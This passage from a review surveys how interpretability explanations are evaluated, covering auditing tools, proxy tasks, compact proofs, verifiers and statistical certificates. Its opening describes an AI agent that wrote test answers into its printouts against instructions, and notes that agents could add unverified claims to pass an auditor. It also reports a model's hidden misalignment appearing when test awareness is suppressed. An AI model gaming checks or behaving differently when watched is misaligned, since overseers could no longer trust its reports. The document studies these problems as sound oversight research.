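The tool is weak because it checks what a report includes and not what the researchers did. Adding the sentence "The result held on new sentences and with five random seeds" to the invented report would probably turn two fails into passes, whether or not the sentence was true. An AI agent that writes explanations could learn to include such sentences, especially if its developers rewarded it for passing. The agent in Singh and colleagues' experiment wrote test answers into its printouts despite instructions not to.

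Lan and colleagues suggest that future agents could rerun a study's code as well as read its claims. People could inspect the rerun without trusting either the authors or the auditor, which would reduce the problem further. Lan and colleagues propose automation because there are too many claims to trace by hand, but they want people to make the final judgement. People would probably have to concentrate on the claims that other claims rely on most, and a map of dependencies could help find them.

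### Judging methods by results

The interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind prefers to judge methods by what they accomplish. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal that researchers can't yet test directly. One possible proxy task is finding a motive that someone has deliberately planted in a model. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and adding complexity only if they fail.

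This position has an advantage over label scores. Labels from Heap and colleagues' untrained networks scored well but would be useless for finding a planted motive. The team's emphasis on simple methods also guards against crediting a complicated tool for something a prompt could have done.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. Simple steering (adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one) was more effective there than complex methods. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review of the team's position, reports that subtracting a direction for test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%. According to the review, the higher figure is more believable.

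Researchers should also subtract random directions of the same size as a control, because changing a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour in many ways. If the score stayed near 0%, the 8% would be good evidence that suspicion had been suppressing bad behaviour. If random directions also raised it to 8%, the result would show only that disturbing the model makes it behave worse. Comparing the result with a simpler method would not settle this, because the simpler method might succeed for the same wrong reason. Meloux and colleagues' dead-salmon argument therefore applies to practical success as well as to explanations.

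Lan and colleagues reply to the general view that practical success is enough by pointing out that someone still has to define success, and that a method can steer a model well on a benchmark but fail on cases the benchmark omitted. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* similarly warns that researchers may not notice when a proxy task stops tracking the goal it stands for. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a different objection, that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. That is a reason to fund some research without an immediate use, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular explanation is correct.

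### An accurate explanation that nobody can follow

Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, each clear, that no person could process as a whole. Such a rule could still correctly predict when a model will refuse a request, and researchers could test it on new inputs, confirm it with interventions and find it again in repeated runs.

| Proposal | Would it reject the rule? | Deciding requirement |
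|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | No | None of the three standards concerns readers |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Possibly | Simplicity |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | Yes, if researchers test people | Human interpretability |
| Lan and colleagues | Probably not | Small size, but only for circuits |
| Google DeepMind | Not if it works on the task | Success on proxy tasks |
| Barbiero and colleagues | Yes | Limits on what the reader can process |

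Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a more extreme case, a complete record of every calculation a network makes for one input. This record is accurate, precise and falsifiable, and it counts as an explanation under their definition. They still call it a bad one, mainly because it is no simpler than the network. But they let researchers trade one virtue against another, so someone who cares mostly about accuracy could still prefer the thousand-condition rule to a shorter one that is sometimes wrong.

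Simplicity is also different from readability. The transformer that learned clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms has a fairly short explanation, but many people would struggle to follow it. Anyone can understand a list of 500 towns, though it takes far more bits to write down.

Lan and colleagues treat human scoring as a red flag when it is the main evidence for a claim, because people's ratings are inconsistent and hard to collect at scale. This is reasonable for faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg also thought human raters could not judge. For readability, however, researchers need to measure people's performance. They could follow both proposals by using interventions to test whether the rule is true, then testing whether participants can use it.

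The thousand-condition rule could pass even the test with people. A patient participant with a whole day could work through every condition and predict the model's answer without understanding why the conditions belong together. A time limit would prevent this, but the researchers would have to choose it for a particular kind of reader. An auditor might have a week to study an explanation, while a doctor in an emergency ward might have two minutes, so the same explanation could pass for the auditor and fail for the doctor.

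## Proofs and statistical certificates for explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated several methods and were most hopeful about turning an explanation into a mathematical proof about the model. Anyone can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it, and the same is true of a statistical test if its designers state exactly what they sampled. So far, useful proofs exist only for toy networks and small parts of larger ones. Statistical certificates already work on GPT-2, but they guarantee less than proofs do.

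### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so anyone can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. This soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With twenty numbers instead of four, it would take about 2⁷⁰ (a billion trillion) times as much computation as training GPT-3.

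A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so its author must know what those inputs have in common. The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. On the input 39, 39, 39, 40, the attention ratio is 1 : 1 : 1 : 3.44, so 40 gets 53% of the attention and the three 39s together get 47%. If this account is right, no other input whose largest number is 40 is harder, so a model that passes this case will also pass the others.

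The account is incomplete, though, because the last number in the input also affects the output directly, without going through the attention head. On the average figures for the 151 models, copying gives 40 a lead of only about 1.5 over 39 in the hard case, while the direct effects are typically about 2.5 in size. The real models almost always answer correctly, but a short proof can't calculate the direct effects for every input. It has to allow for the most damaging ones, so this input counts as a failure, and the proven accuracy is lower than the real accuracy.

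Knowing more about the model can recover some of the loss. Suppose one part of a sum is 10 and another is −10 when a certain number is present, and both are 0 otherwise. The sum is always 0, but adding the two worst cases gives −10. If we know that both parts depend on the same number, we can combine them before taking the worst case. A trick of this kind doubled the guarantee of one short proof.

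| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Medium ("cubic") | The model's division into three paths, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short ("sub-cubic") | The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Short, without the trick | The whole explanation | 2 million | 34.9% |

A proof's length and tightness measure understanding only when taken together. An empty proof establishes that accuracy is at least 0%, and an exhaustive one gives the exact figure, but neither requires any knowledge of the model. Someone who understands the model can prove a higher minimum accuracy at the same length, or the same minimum with a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the short proof. Several of these replaced the attention calculation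 with a simple approximation and gave better guarantees for models that the approximation fitted more closely. The researchers also reused the strategies on 604 more models with longer inputs. For inputs of twenty numbers, the medium proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

### Settling a disagreement with proofs

Proofs can also help decide between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn all three accounts of these networks into proofs: their own and the older ones by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues. Their main example was a network that receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs.

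Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. For each input, it calculates how far ahead the right answer is in the copy, and how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the copy. If some of the lead is certain to remain, the real network must be right on that input. A false explanation makes the copy a poor match, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy, but it cannot raise that figure above the true accuracy. A reader therefore has to trust the program but not whoever supplied the explanation.

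The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time an exhaustive check takes. The two older accounts gave no useful guarantee. This is better evidence than a judge model's preference, but it isn't decisive, because Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for their rivals' explanations as well as their own, and better proofs might have given the older accounts stronger guarantees.

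### Small errors that add up

The biggest obstacle for Gross and colleagues was that small errors accumulate. When they approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Real errors partly cancel, but nobody could give a short reason why they must.

The problem gets worse with depth. If a layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most *K*, and the explanation of that layer adds an error *e*, then

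error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + e

With K = 3 and e = 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after the next three. If the activations have a length of about 1, a bound of 4.0 is useless, even if the real error is only 0.2.

Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. In a test on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the guarantees were meaningful within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models". Much of the error arises when several features act on one neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest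 feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but reconstruction error rose by 20%.

So by June 2026 this approach had not produced a useful guarantee for a complete language model, even one far smaller than GPT-2 XL. Gross and colleagues had suggested estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which might scale better but would no longer give a proof.

### Guarantees for a small neighbourhood

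Other researchers make the task easier by proving claims about inputs close to a known one. They use verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output across all inputs in a region.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits in image networks that provably stay close to the full network's output for every image within a set distance of the chosen ones. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image. The paper also shows that the usual test of whether a circuit is minimal, removing one part at a time, can miss unnecessary parts. Suppose a network should output *x₂*, and its circuit has three parts that compute *x₂*, *x₁* and *x₁*. The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, so the two copies of *x₁* cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so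 all three look necessary, but the circuit still works if both copies of *x₁* are removed. The invented bracket circuit in the last section could have had the same flaw, since its researchers removed only one head at a time.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves similar statements about attention in transformers, for example that the tokens a head attends to most stay the same throughout a small neighbourhood of one input.

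The neighbourhood matters because explanations can change even when the meaning of a text stays the same. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest sparse autoencoder features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap was equivalent to keeping eight or nine of the 20. In their illustration, a paraphrase changes the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, and an auditor who relies on them approves a request that should have been refused.

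They then calculated how far an autoencoder's reconstruction could depart from GPT-2's activations anywhere in a region around a sentence. The gap was larger in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer to make it easier to verify cut the guaranteed maximum gap by about 90%, yet only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff hope to combine such guarantees for each layer into one for the whole model, but the region they could handle in this layer was about five times too small.

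### Matching a network under swaps

Sampling measures the errors that actually occur, so it avoids accumulating worst-case errors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies sampling to claims about causes inside a network. Many of these claims take the form of a causal abstraction, a simpler model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Changing these variables affects the model in the same way that changing the corresponding parts affects the network.

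Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the explanation is that it adds the first two, holds the subtotal in a specified set of neurons, then adds the third. Researchers can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of one run with the same part of another. They run the network on (1, 2, 4), where the subtotal should be 3, and on (5, 3, 0), where it should be 8. Then they repeat the first run with the supposed subtotal neurons set to their values from the second. If the explanation is right, the network should now answer 8 + 4 = 12. If it still answers 7, those neurons don't carry the subtotal. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2's year neurons in much the same way.

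One success could be luck, so the claim needs to be about an average. Let the score *Z* be 0 if the network and the simple model agree after a swap, and 1 if they disagree. Then

fidelity = 1 − average of Z, over inputs drawn from D and swaps drawn from Π

The researchers have to declare *D*, the distribution of inputs, and Π, the distribution of swaps. Other scores also work if they have fixed limits.

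### How many tests are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for any score between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. The chance that the average of *n* independent tests is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). To keep this chance below δ, researchers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 tests.

The guarantee holds only if the researchers chose to run 738 tests in advance. If they check the result along the way and stop when it looks good, each check gives them another chance to be wrong. With ten checks at 5% each, the risk could be as high as 50%. A simple correction limits the risk to 0.5% per check, which raises the number of tests to ln(400)/0.005, or 1,199.

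With a confidence sequence, researchers don't have to plan when to look at the results. It gives an interval after every test, and the chance that at least one of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5%. One construction divides the 5% among infinitely many looks by giving look *n* a share proportional to 1/n². Researchers can then stop whenever they like, but they need 4,172 tests to reach a margin of 0.05.

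Asiaee's preferred construction needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little, and it works like a bet. To test whether the fidelity could be as low as 0.95, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on agreement at odds that would be fair if the fidelity were 0.95. With the largest bet the method allows, each agreement multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.025 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.525. If the fidelity really were 0.95, the capital would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An explanation that never fails reaches that threshold after 122 agreements, since 1.025¹²² is just over 20. The actual method starts with smaller bets and took 125 tests.

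Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that have caused failures, but this would make the explanation look worse than it is on average. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the swap's probability under Π divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. Suppose a swap has a probability of 1% under Π, and 70% of the tests are drawn from Π while 30% come from a second sampler that picks this swap half the time. The swap's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157, so each of its results gets a weight of 0.01/0.157, or about 0.06.

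### The same explanation at 69% and 99%

The first experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256 by several methods and treated each smaller network as an explanation of the original. In each test, every remaining unit had a fixed chance of taking its value from another image.

| How the 256 units were chosen | Fidelity, 50% chance of a swap | Fidelity, 10% chance of a swap | Tests to certify 90% fidelity at a 10% chance |
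|---|---|---|---|
| Units that vary most | 0.69 | 0.99 | 64 |
| Others merged into those kept | 0.56 | 0.98 | 93 |
| At random | 0.52 | 0.95 | 249 |

The choice of Π changed the results more than the choice of explanation did. A paper that reported only the 10% column could truthfully claim a certified fidelity above 90%, though no network came close to that when half the units changed. In the last row, a random choice of units received the certificate, so a certificate doesn't show that anyone has worked out which units matter. Researchers still need a comparison such as the null models of Meloux and colleagues.

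The second set of experiments used the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. Asiaee gave the model an altered prompt that disrupted its answer, restored some attention heads to their values on the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. If the preference is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the altered one and 3 after the repair, the recovery is (3 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.83. A recovery above 1 counts as 1, so a repair that overshoots gets the same score as an exact one.

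A circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972, and 357 tests were enough to certify that the true average was at least 0.95. But three of those heads alone reached 0.964. The certificate is good evidence that restoring the 13 heads recovers the answer, but it gives little information about what the other ten contribute.

Asiaee also tried to make the intervals fail by checking the result after every ten tests and stopping as soon as a chosen value could be ruled out. Over 500 such runs, the betting method's 95% interval contained the true fidelity 96.6% of the time. In a separate comparison with five runs per method, an adaptive sampler that learned from past failures needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. It typically took 118 tests rather than 88 to show that a poor explanation was below 70% fidelity, and 3,800 rather than 1,217 to certify a good one.

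### What the certificates leave open

Gross and colleagues' proofs are about a model's behaviour. A proven accuracy of 95.3% on four numbers means the model is right on at least that share of inputs, but it could be wrong on the rest, which number nearly 800,000. The method can handle any formally defined property, but nobody has a formal definition of deceiving a user, so an auditor could not use it to prove that a model does not deceive users.

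Asiaee's certificates cover an average effect over the declared inputs and swaps. If a model behaves differently on one input in a million, 4,172 random tests will miss it more than 99% of the time. Asiaee claims only to estimate a score reliably, not to have chosen a score that captures the right causal structure. A certificate makes a claim easier to falsify by defining exactly what it covers, but people still have to judge whether the claim is worth knowing.

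Statistical certificates scale well to large numbers of explanations. To certify a million labels to within 0.05, with at most a 5% chance of any mistake among them, Hoeffding's inequality requires 3,501 tests per label, less than five times as many as for a single label. Computers could run all 3.5 billion tests, and people could inspect the sampling code once instead of reading every label. This would first require a reliable way to turn each label into predictions.

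Neither kind of certificate requires anyone to understand the explanation. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write some of their mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A reader who trusts Lean can accept a theorem proved this way after reading only its statement.

Even the short proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers involve about two million arithmetic operations. At one operation per second, a person would need more than three weeks without sleep to follow them. People understand these models because the researchers also described how the attention head works: it attends to larger numbers and copies them. A machine-found proof about a larger model might not come with such a simple explanation.
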